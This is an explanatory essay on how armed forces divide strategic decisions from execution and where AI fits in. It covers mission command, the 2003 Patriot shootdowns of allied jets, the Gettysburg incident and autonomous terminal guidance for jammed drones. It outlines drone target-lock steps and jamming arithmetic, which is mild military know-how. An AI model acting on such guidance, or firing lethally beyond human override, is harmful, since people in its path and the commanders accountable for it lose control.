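# Strategic decision and operational execution in military command with AI

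## How armed forces separate deciding from carrying out

Military command is the system of authority through which a state turns a political decision to use force into the actions of people and machines in the field. Armed forces divide this work by rank. Political leaders and the most senior commanders make strategic decisions about whether to fight, against whom, for what aims and within what limits on force. Everyone below them handles operational execution, which means carrying out those decisions through campaigns, missions and strikes. At each link in the chain of command, an officer may decide some things and must refer others upward. Decision rights are the rules for who may decide what, and under which conditions.

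Armed forces use artificial intelligence at several points in the chain of command. It picks out targets in drone footage, drafts plans, guides vehicles that have lost radio contact and sifts intelligence. None of these systems holds a rank, and what each one in effect decides can change within minutes, when a radio link fails or an operator runs out of time to check its output. Most of the ideas that help sort out who decides what are older than computers, because generals long ago had to work out how to command subordinates they could not see.

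### The three levels of war

At the strategic level of war, leaders set aims and allot resources. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns that link those aims to battles. At the tactical level, units fight the battles.

The Allied invasion of Sicily in July 1943 involved strategic, operational and tactical decisions. At Casablanca that January, Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and their chiefs of staff made the strategic decision to invade Sicily after North Africa. They hoped to secure Mediterranean shipping, draw German forces away from the Russian front and increase the pressure on Italy. General Dwight Eisenhower and his commanders then planned the campaign at the operational level. They decided to land the British Eighth Army in the south-east of the island and the American Seventh Army on the south coast, and to drop paratroopers inland to shield the American beaches.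 About 3,400 of those paratroopers jumped on the night of 9 July, and each group made tactical decisions about how to deal with the road or pillbox in front of it.

Higher and lower levels influence each other. According to the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), the higher levels provide the context that keeps battles from becoming disconnected actions, and the results of battles keep the higher aims realistic.

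The word "operational" is confusing because it has two meanings. The operational level of war is the middle level, where Eisenhower's planners worked. Operational execution means carrying out a strategic choice at any level, so a sergeant who attacked a pillbox in Sicily took part in operational execution at the tactical level.

Eisenhower's position also shows that the distinction between deciding and carrying out depends on the level from which it is viewed. His headquarters was carrying out a choice made by the leaders at Casablanca, but from the viewpoint of a platoon in a landing craft, it had decided nearly everything. Because almost every officer between a head of government and a private soldier does both, armed forces can't rely on a single line between deciders and doers and need rules about which decisions belong at each level.

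### Command, control and rules of engagement

Command is the authority to set aims and give orders, together with responsibility for the result. Control is monitoring and adjusting forces as they carry out the orders. Under the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), only an individual, not a headquarters, can command. A staff can do much of the controlling by collecting reports, comparing them with the plan and telling units to hurry or wait. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) makes much the same distinction and describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity".

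*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Australian description of command that separates what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (makes decisions and leads). A machine could conceivably take over some of the deciding, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a machine to have accountability.

The vocabulary has changed even among professionals. The U.S. Army replaced "command and control" with "mission command" in 2012, then brought the old term back in 2019 because officers were using the new one for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of equipment.

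Commanders delegate authority down the chain of command, and NATO attaches conditions to this. A commander can never delegate more authority than he or she received. The commander can change the terms later or take the authority back while the mission is still running, and remains accountable for how subordinates use it.

Rules of engagement are orders on when and how troops may use force. They apply strategic choices to individual decisions to fire. A government that fears a wider war may forbid its pilots to cross a border, and the ban binds even a pilot who sees a strong military reason to cross it. Within NATO the member governments approve such rules together, and a subordinate commander can generally tighten them but needs permission to loosen them. The wording of a rule affects how much judgement it leaves to soldiers. A rule that lets a soldier respond to "hostile intent" as well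 as to a hostile act, for example, leaves the soldier to judge what the driver of an approaching car is about to do.

### Friction and the case for mission command

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, introduced the military term "friction" for the difference between war on paper and war in practice. Everything in war is simple, he wrote, but the simplest thing is difficult. He compared it to a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before nightfall, but finds no good horses at the next post, then bad roads, then darkness, and ends up glad of any bed. Each of these obstacles is ordinary. In an army, thousands of people face such delays, and the enemy deliberately adds to them.

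Commanders have two broad ways of directing subordinates. Under detailed command, the superior specifies how subordinates are to do a task and requires approval for departures. Under mission command, the superior states what they are to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. For example, a commander using detailed command might order a company to cross a river at a certain ford at six in the morning and halt at the road beyond. A commander using mission command might order the same company to keep enemy reinforcements off that road until noon so that the rest of the division can take the town. If the ford is flooded, a captain with the detailed order needs approval for a new plan, while a captain with the mission order can choose another way to keep reinforcements off the road.

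The second approach developed in Prussia as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, then August von Gneisenau and then Hermann von Boyen led its reform, according to Small Wars Journal. The army tried its new methods in wars against Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and wrote them into its drill regulations in 1888. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, did the most to justify them. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy* credits him with being the first to see that one officer at a central point could no longer direct armies in the field.

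Moltke argued that no plan could reach with certainty "beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force", because each major battle created a new situation that called for new measures. He also thought the benefit of constant intervention from above was mostly an illusion. A general who keeps intervening takes over other people's work, makes them less effective at it, and takes on so much that he cannot finish his own.

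An early American example comes from April 1864, when Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman telling him to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and get as far as he could into enemy country, damaging its resources for war. Grant declined to give him a plan of campaign and asked Sherman to send one instead. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to spare troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, who led another Union force. The reply shows that the method had worked well, because Sherman understood how his campaign served the larger plan.

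Today the U.S. Army defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". It wants tighter control for an air assault, a river crossing or a breach of fortified lines, where many units must act in exact sequence, and looser control for a pursuit. It also tells commanders to consider how well trained their units are, how much they trust those units, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the task is. NATO treats mission command as its general philosophy, combining centralised planning with decentralised execution. It asks commanders to exercise the minimum control that the mission and their subordinates' experience allow.

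An army's adoption of mission command, a doctrine of delegation, is weak evidence that its commanders delegate in practice. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the American army's training command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers "find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere". An internal British review of the 2003 Iraq war found that British orders were more detailed and gave subordinates less freedom than two decades earlier, although the army had adopted mission command in the meantime.

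### How intent lets a subordinate depart from an order

Mission command depends on a short text, the commander's intent. Definitions vary a little. The American one consists of the operation's purpose and the desired end state, and the Australian one that Hepworth and colleagues use adds the method. In either form its job is to guide people when their orders have stopped making sense. The U.S. Army describes the procedure closely enough to set out in steps:

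1. The commander personally writes the intent, in a paragraph or less, so that soldiers two levels further down can remember it.
2. Subordinates follow their orders and the plan for as long as these suit the situation.
3. Something changes. The enemy does something unforeseen, a more serious threat appears, or a better opportunity than the planned one opens up.
4. The subordinate weighs two things: whether a different action would further the higher commander's intent, and whether the gain is worth the risk of throwing other units out of step.
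5. If time permits, the subordinate reports the new situation and recommends a course, so that the commander can judge the effect on the whole force and arrange support.
6. If the commander is out of reach, or the opportunity will pass too soon, the subordinate must depart from the order. In case of doubt the subordinate should act, provided the action stays within the intent, and report as soon as possible.

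The sixth step is obligatory under this doctrine, so an officer who keeps following an obsolete plan just because nobody cancelled it has failed in a duty. A subordinate may depart from the plan to serve the commander's intent, but may not break the law of war or the rules of engagement.

The paratroop drop over Sicily shows the procedure under very bad conditions. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the men far from their drop zones, and most of the plan's instructions about where to assemble and what to seize no longer applied. Small groups cut telephone lines, blocked roads and attacked any Axis positions they found, including 16 pillboxes that covered key roads. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The U.S. Army tells the story to teach initiative and gives the scattered groups much of the credit for the operation's success, though one anecdote can't establish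 that. It does illustrate that the order's purpose was still usable after the drop, because the men no longer had their assigned places but knew they were there to keep the enemy away from the beaches.

### Who decides, who talks, who knows

"Centralised" and "decentralised" are too imprecise to describe what happened that night. In *Understanding Command and Control* (2006), David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two American specialists in command, described command arrangements more precisely by the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction among the people involved, and the distribution of information. At one extreme, a single commander decides everything, people speak only to their immediate superiors and subordinates, and information goes to those with an official need for it. At the other, which Alberts and Hayes called the edge, decision rights are spread widely, anyone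 can talk to anyone, and nearly all information is available to nearly everyone.

The scheme is useful because it separates dimensions that can change independently. In Sicily, the drop disrupted the pattern of interaction and cut each group off from information about the others. Decision rights therefore had to shift downward, which the existing doctrine of initiative allowed. A live video link, by contrast, gives a distant headquarters information it never had before without changing the written allocation of decision rights, though it may change who decides in practice.

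### Does the line between deciding and executing hold?

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for this separation in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He described officers as members of a profession whose expertise is the management of violence, and argued that a state gets both obedience and competence if it lets them decide matters within that expertise. Politicians set the goals, while officers advise them, carry out their decisions and stay out of politics. Huntington called this objective civilian control. He contrasted it with subjective control, in which civilian groups secure officers' loyalty by drawing them into the groups' own politics, which he thought damaged both the army and the state.

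Eliot Cohen argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that some of the most successful wartime leaders, including Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, had little regard for the boundary between political and military decisions. When Churchill read the report of a 1941 exercise that assumed five German divisions had landed in Norfolk, he sent the army a series of questions about how they had got there and who had made that assumption. Cohen also argued that generals disagree with one another, so a politician who defers to expertise must still choose an expert, and that a seemingly technical matter can determine whether a war serves its purpose. He called the right relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the politician makes the final decision.

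Clausewitz's view supports Cohen's here. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) builds on his view that war is an act of policy, and that nobody can sensibly consider its means apart from their purpose. Huntington and Cohen agree about who holds the final right to decide, but disagree about whether a political leader can know that execution still serves the aim without looking into it. Cohen's argument seems to me too strong in only one respect. The four leaders he studies were exceptionally able and their sides won, which leaves largely open what happens when ordinary leaders look into execution in the same way.

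The actions of junior troops can also blur the line between deciding and carrying out. In 1999 General Charles Krulak, then Commandant of the U.S. Marine Corps, published an article about an imaginary "strategic corporal" on a peacekeeping mission, who has to handle rival militias and a crashed helicopter in front of television cameras. The corporal's formal authority is limited and purely tactical, but one wrong shot on camera could turn opinion at home or wreck the mission's political aim. Krulak's remedy was better training and more trust for junior leaders. A nervous government could instead decide to watch the corporal more closely.

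Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that networks now give political and strategic leaders real-time control over tactical action, and that the commander may change from a coach who guides a team into a chess player who moves the pieces. If strategic headquarters can follow and direct a patrol as if on the spot, they add, the operational level between them may disappear. They draw on history and doctrine and do not measure how often senior leaders interfere this way, but there are reports of it. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching live drone footage of a compound and then chose the size of the bomb himself. Major Salvatore Corrado's 2025 thesis, summarized in *Mission Command*, a collection from the U.S. Army's training command (T2COM), describes how the habit starts: a tactical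 commander improvises, a senior one sees the deviation on the data feed and feels compelled to step in, and after this happens enough times the subordinate stops improvising.

Cohen's argument does little to justify what that general did. Churchill asked questions to test whether the army's assumptions made sense, and the army still had to answer them and do the planning. A general who chooses the bomb is doing a junior officer's job and putting off his own, which is what Moltke warned about.

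More data may move decisions up to senior commanders or down to their subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues see command shifting toward decentralisation, because digital forces produce more information than a centre can handle. Both outcomes are plausible, since a display shared by everyone from an operator to a president can help a captain act alone or help a general act for him. Which one occurs depends on whether the senior commander has explicitly given up the right to decide and keeps to that when the display makes it tempting to intervene.

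### Three places for an AI system

An AI system could serve in the command structure as an instrument, a staff adviser or a subordinate. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that armed forces should settle in doctrine whether they regard AI as a technical tool or an agent. This matters because each role implies different decision rights, and the same software can change roles depending on how a unit uses it.

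An instrument has no decision rights. People decide what it is for, when to switch it on and what settings it uses, and it then does what they set it to do. This description fits a guided shell well, but it fits an autonomous weapon less well, because once activated the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The people who chose its settings made the decision to fire in general terms, perhaps months earlier, without seeing the particular target. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat object to the idea of AI as a neutral instrument for a related reason. They argue that political and ethical choices are built into a system's design, where the commander who uses it cannot see them. If they are right, an army that calls a system an instrument has to treat the people who design and configure it as holders of decision rights, and say which choices they may make.

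A staff adviser may propose actions but not order them. Decision support systems have the same role, since they gather information or propose options and leave the formal decision to a person. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe such AI as a digital extension of the commander's staff. They want it to condense the mass of data coming up from the field and send each unit only what it needs, because people decide worse when they have too much information. However, the U.S. Army wants information to reach the lowest possible level so that subordinates can tell when an order no longer fits. Matei and Reed do not fully account for the risk that a filter could remove an unusual detail showing that the plan has failed.

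Advisers can also end up deciding. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who lacks the knowledge to judge a proposal tends to approve it, and whoever proposed it then holds real authority. Software adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Matei and Reed themselves cite a warning from the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that this bias could leave AI systems in effect commanding human teams. To use the right to refuse in practice, a commander therefore needs time, independent information and staff who can check proposals.

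A subordinate receives a task and an intent, with a delegated right to choose how to proceed. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine a soldier giving an autonomous swarm a commander's intent, with an objective, a purpose, limits and preferences, and getting back an estimate of the chances of success. They make this conditional on the soldier and the algorithm sharing reference points of the kind that human officers build up through years of shared schooling and exercises. In 2020, Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele proposed that mission-type orders for swarms could take the form of pre-programmed mission profiles, an idea T2COM also summarises. But a profile that fixes the swarm's behaviour in advance tells it how to do the task, which is detailed command by the Army's definition. A machine subordinate in the full sense would need the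 right to abandon its instructions when they stop serving the purpose. It is an open question whether any machine can meet the conditions that armies set before they give a human that right.

In all three places, current doctrine leaves responsibility with people. The U.S. Army lets commanders delegate authority but never responsibility, and the American defence department's ethical principles for AI, as Vestner reports them, hold its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI systems. The same rule governs delegation to human subordinates, but a lieutenant who misuses delegated authority also has to answer to the captain, and can lose a command or face a court martial. A machine cannot be held to account in this way, so a captain who delegates part of a decision to one still bears all the blame.

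## Patriot air defence in 2003: firing rules set in advance

Patriot is an air and missile defence system that the US Army has fielded since 1984. It is close to a pure instrument, because people write its firing rules before a battle and a computer applies them to whatever the radar detects. The rules are ordinary if-then code, and the system does not learn from data. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units stopped all or nearly all of the Iraqi missiles they fired at. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

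### How a battery decides what to shoot

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a display. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It then classifies the track, mainly by its flight profile. The battery can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The computer treats a missing answer as evidence that the object is hostile.

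Hawley (2017) explained in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot's engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews to leave the automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for an operator to handle each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' training and experience level.

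In 2003 people outside the control station made most of the choices behind a Patriot shot. Engineers had written the classification criteria in advance. Higher command had issued the rules of engagement, which assigned Patriot to defence against ballistic missiles and let a battery fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. The battalion headquarters normally gave its batteries identification codes and a wider picture of the air, and it could order launchers to standby or ready. The crew made the last choice, whether to let a particular shot go ahead.

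### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and their IFF query got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly. If the battery crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

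Several other checks could have saved the Tornado. Its IFF equipment had probably lost power without a cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft without IFF. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, judged that relay too slow for the crew to check the contact with headquarters in time. The planners of the return routes had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions.

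Accounts differ on how much of this the machine did. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, wrote that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator approved the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Both descriptions can be true. An operator may well have had to approve the shot, but the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had almost no other information. An Army investigation that Scharre cites criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Although the crew had formal authority over the shot, whoever had written the classification criteria had largely determined the decision.

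US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If this conclusion is right, following the rules did not prevent the crew from killing two allies.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

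After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley thought the commanders wanted a second look before each shot. The order gave them one, but it also meant that when a battery was in automatic mode, readying a launcher was now the same as permitting it to fire.

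On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explained that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker apparently locked on to an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns.

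Central Command's published summary instead found that two batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Scharre treats the reason the interceptor hit the jet as unresolved. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

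A human gun crew told to get ready would have understood that nobody had yet ordered them to fire. The computer responded only to the position of a switch, so it could not take the tactical director's intent into account.

The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the particular shot. Getting that approval often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley wrote that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight and that the coalition was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

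### The Defense Science Board's numbers

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Board counted eight definite successes and one probable one. The Board was much more critical of Patriot's record on friendly fire. It found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. The various air defence systems could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Board also thought that Patriot's software, displays and training suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

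In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. That is about 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, which the Board rounded to 4,000 to one.

Suppose that Patriot correctly classifies every real missile and misclassifies a friendly flight as a missile with probability *e*. With 41,000 friendly flights and 9 real missiles, the expected number of false alarms is 41,000 × *e*, and the share of all alarms that are false is 41,000*e* / (41,000*e* + 9).

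| Error rate per friendly flight (*e*) | False alarms | Real missiles | False share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |

Even if a system correctly identified 999 of every 1,000 friendly flights, a crew in 2003 that saw its alarm and knew nothing else should have judged a friendly aircraft much more likely than a missile. False alarms would have outnumbered real ones at any error rate worse than about 1 in 4,600. In a heavy attack with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, a system with the same accuracy would raise only one false alarm for every 1,000 real ones, and trusting it would be sensible.

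The rates in the table are illustrative because the Board published no measured rate of misclassification. Hawley counts two wrong engagements out of eleven, so most of the shots were right. But one aircraft could pass many batteries, and each might misclassify it. The Board counted about 60 fire units and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If all 60 units observed every flight once, and each observation had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of error, about 25 flights would still be misclassified.

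By the same arithmetic, a second, independent test that caught 99 of every 100 mistakes would cut the 41 false alarms in the middle row to fewer than one. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no such test, because Mode 4 was silent, Mode 1 was not loaded and there was no data link.

### Assumptions that outlived their conditions

Each rule made sense under some conditions. Broad criteria suit an army that may have to fight anywhere, and a self-defence rule is reasonable if the classification behind it is reliable. In 2003 these conditions did not hold, but the rules stayed in force. Under mission command, a subordinate has a duty to depart from an obsolete order. The computer had no such duty, and the crew, who did, had only one minute and a single display to act on it.

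People higher up had more time, but each organisation held only part of the information. The air operations centre managed the flights, the battalion had a battery without a data link, and the Army had the results of its own exercises. The investigations do not describe anyone as responsible for comparing the software's assumptions with the actual traffic over Kuwait and Iraq. McCarthy recommended that the Army reconsider whether a battery should operate on its own where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats.

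In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence command, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. According to Ding, operational tests had also already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to operator training. He blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The contractor, Raytheon, set the requirements first and tested the system with its users near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design.

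Scharre instead calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly linked systems eventually produce despite precautions. Ding's explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better, because the Army already knew about the poor IFF and the risk of misclassification. Ding accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown is closer to Scharre's model, since the interference was hard to foresee.

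### The case for firing at machine speed

Slowing decisions down is not a general remedy, because some attacks leave no time for it. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, and that such an attack requires a high level of automation. The record of 2003 supports him. Patriot's nine successes came from preset authority to fire at a narrow class of targets, and it did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

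People also make mistakes when deciding whether to fire. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, concluded that requiring a human decision for each shot would not eliminate the risk to civilians. It thought that moving critical decisions to an earlier stage, as the international force in Afghanistan did from 2009, had worked better. This is a good argument for deciding in advance, provided that someone revises the decisions for the current war, which nobody had done for Patriot's missile criteria.

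In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that American law guarantee a human at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, except for time-critical defensive systems. The exemption is sensible. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but they lacked a second source of information, and more time would not have supplied one. Hawley similarly wrote that "positive human control", a long-standing requirement for air defence that resembles the later US directive on autonomous weapons, could in practice mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

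### Friendly fire in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

Air defenders still shoot down aircraft on their own side, though the best-documented recent cases do not involve an automatic mode. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). All six airmen survived. People familiar with the case suspected that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot them down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If they were right, a pilot fired the missiles, and the incident is not evidence about preset firing rules.

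A closer parallel occurred in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time, when the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking American ships. The cruiser shot down one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The captain decided to fire. The ship's IFF had been failing, but the sailors on watch did not know it was out, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that showed friendly positions had also been unreliable and had gone down for about three hours that evening. After reports of friendly fire came in, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported.

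Here the same kinds of failure that had isolated the Patriot battery in Kuwait misled a human commander, and the Navy's investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy relieved him. It then discovered that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, and spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system. In an admission with no counterpart in the published findings from 2003, the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote as part of the investigation that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the carrier's group, and that an accurate assessment would have prompted more questioning and better backup.

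## Uncrewed vehicles that lose contact with their commander

The Gettysburg lost its data link through faults, but in Ukraine both armies deliberately cut each other's links, because most of their drones need a continuous radio signal from a pilot. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts drones' share of strike missions at roughly 80 per cent on both sides. A defender who could reliably cut those signals would stop many of the other side's attacks, so Russian and Ukrainian engineers have automated parts of the pilot's job on board the drone.

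### Finishing an attack without the pilot

A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's picture through goggles and steers by radio until the drone hits a vehicle or a trench. To stop it, the defender transmits noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands. In open air the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the noise reaching the drone exceeds the pilot's signal by a factor of

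(jammer's power / pilot's power) × (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

If a pilot 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer 500 metres from it transmit with equal power, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times as strong as the command. This ratio grows as the drone approaches a jammer near its target, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it. Even without jamming, hills and the curve of the earth can block the signal when the drone flies low.

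Onboard guidance covers those last seconds. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. The pilot finds a target in the picture and marks it.
2. A small computer in the drone stores the appearance of the marked patch.
3. In each new picture the computer searches for the best match and measures how far it lies off the drone's course.
4. The computer steers to correct the difference.
5. If the radio link fails, the computer repeats steps 3 and 4 until the drone strikes.

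The Russian magazine Expert cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about Ukrainian drones that stay locked on a chosen target after losing contact with their operator. The magazine also reports that in November 2025 the Russian state corporation Rostec announced series production of the GOEN-60, a camera system for strike drones that uses a neural network to detect targets.

Expert treats steering a drone to an object and deciding what to attack as different kinds of authority. In the procedure above, the machine only steers, since the pilot picked the target before the link failed. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack, for instance if a civilian walks into view. This matters little if the drone flies on alone for a few seconds, but more if it does so for ten minutes, because the situation has much more time to change.

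In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis describing the V2U, a Russian strike drone, as able to search for and select targets by itself. With such a drone, a person decides where to send it and what type of target it should attack, and the software selects the particular truck or gun to hit.

### Hit rates, scale and limits

Published hit rates are rough. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, wrote in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who later co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that onboard guidance could raise the success rate from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80. An improvement from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed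 per hit from about seven to fewer than one and a half.

These estimates come from field research rather than controlled trials, and the higher figure is not necessarily typical of the whole front. This type of guidance helps only after a pilot has flown the drone close enough to see something worth marking. Smoke, trees or a similar vehicle nearby can make the computer lose the marked patch or follow the wrong one.

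The scale of drone warfare is easier to establish than the scale of autonomy. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine there. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. That total is weak evidence of how often machines choose targets, because the usual Shahed flies to coordinates that planners entered before launch.

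In both armies, one first-person-view drone strike still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. This gives both a reason to automate even where nobody is jamming. Expert notes that the more drones one operator manages, the more often the operator must leave a decision to the onboard software.

CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements can be partly reconciled because definitions of autonomy differ. CSIS considers a drone truly autonomous if it receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. Under the American definition, an autonomous weapon only has to select and engage targets after someone activates it. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, the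 V2U meets the American definition but not CSIS's standard.

Both armies also control some drones through a long, thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect, so the pilot still makes every decision. The drone has to carry the spool, and the fibre can snag or break, which limits range and manoeuvre.

### From human control to human command

Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have long used the phrase "meaningful human control" for what people should keep when weapons become autonomous. They have never agreed on a definition. Hepworth and colleagues, who work on robotics and defence in Australia, find four elements that recur in the literature:

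- Operators have enough training and information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene to change, stop or redirect the system, with enough time to do so.
- Designers have built and tested the system so that it behaves predictably.
- Someone is accountable at every stage from design to disposal.

Hepworth and colleagues read these together as a supervisory relationship, in which an operator oversees the system directly and can step in. They object that such supervision fails in the conditions of the Ukrainian front, because the enemy can attack the permanent link it requires, and an operator who must follow each action loses the speed that justified the autonomy. They add that armies don't assign responsibility this way among people. A colonel commands a lieutenant and answers for the outcome without supervising the lieutenant's every movement.

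Under the proposed "meaningful human command", the commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine works out how to carry out that intent within those limits. It may even split the task and pass the parts to other machines.

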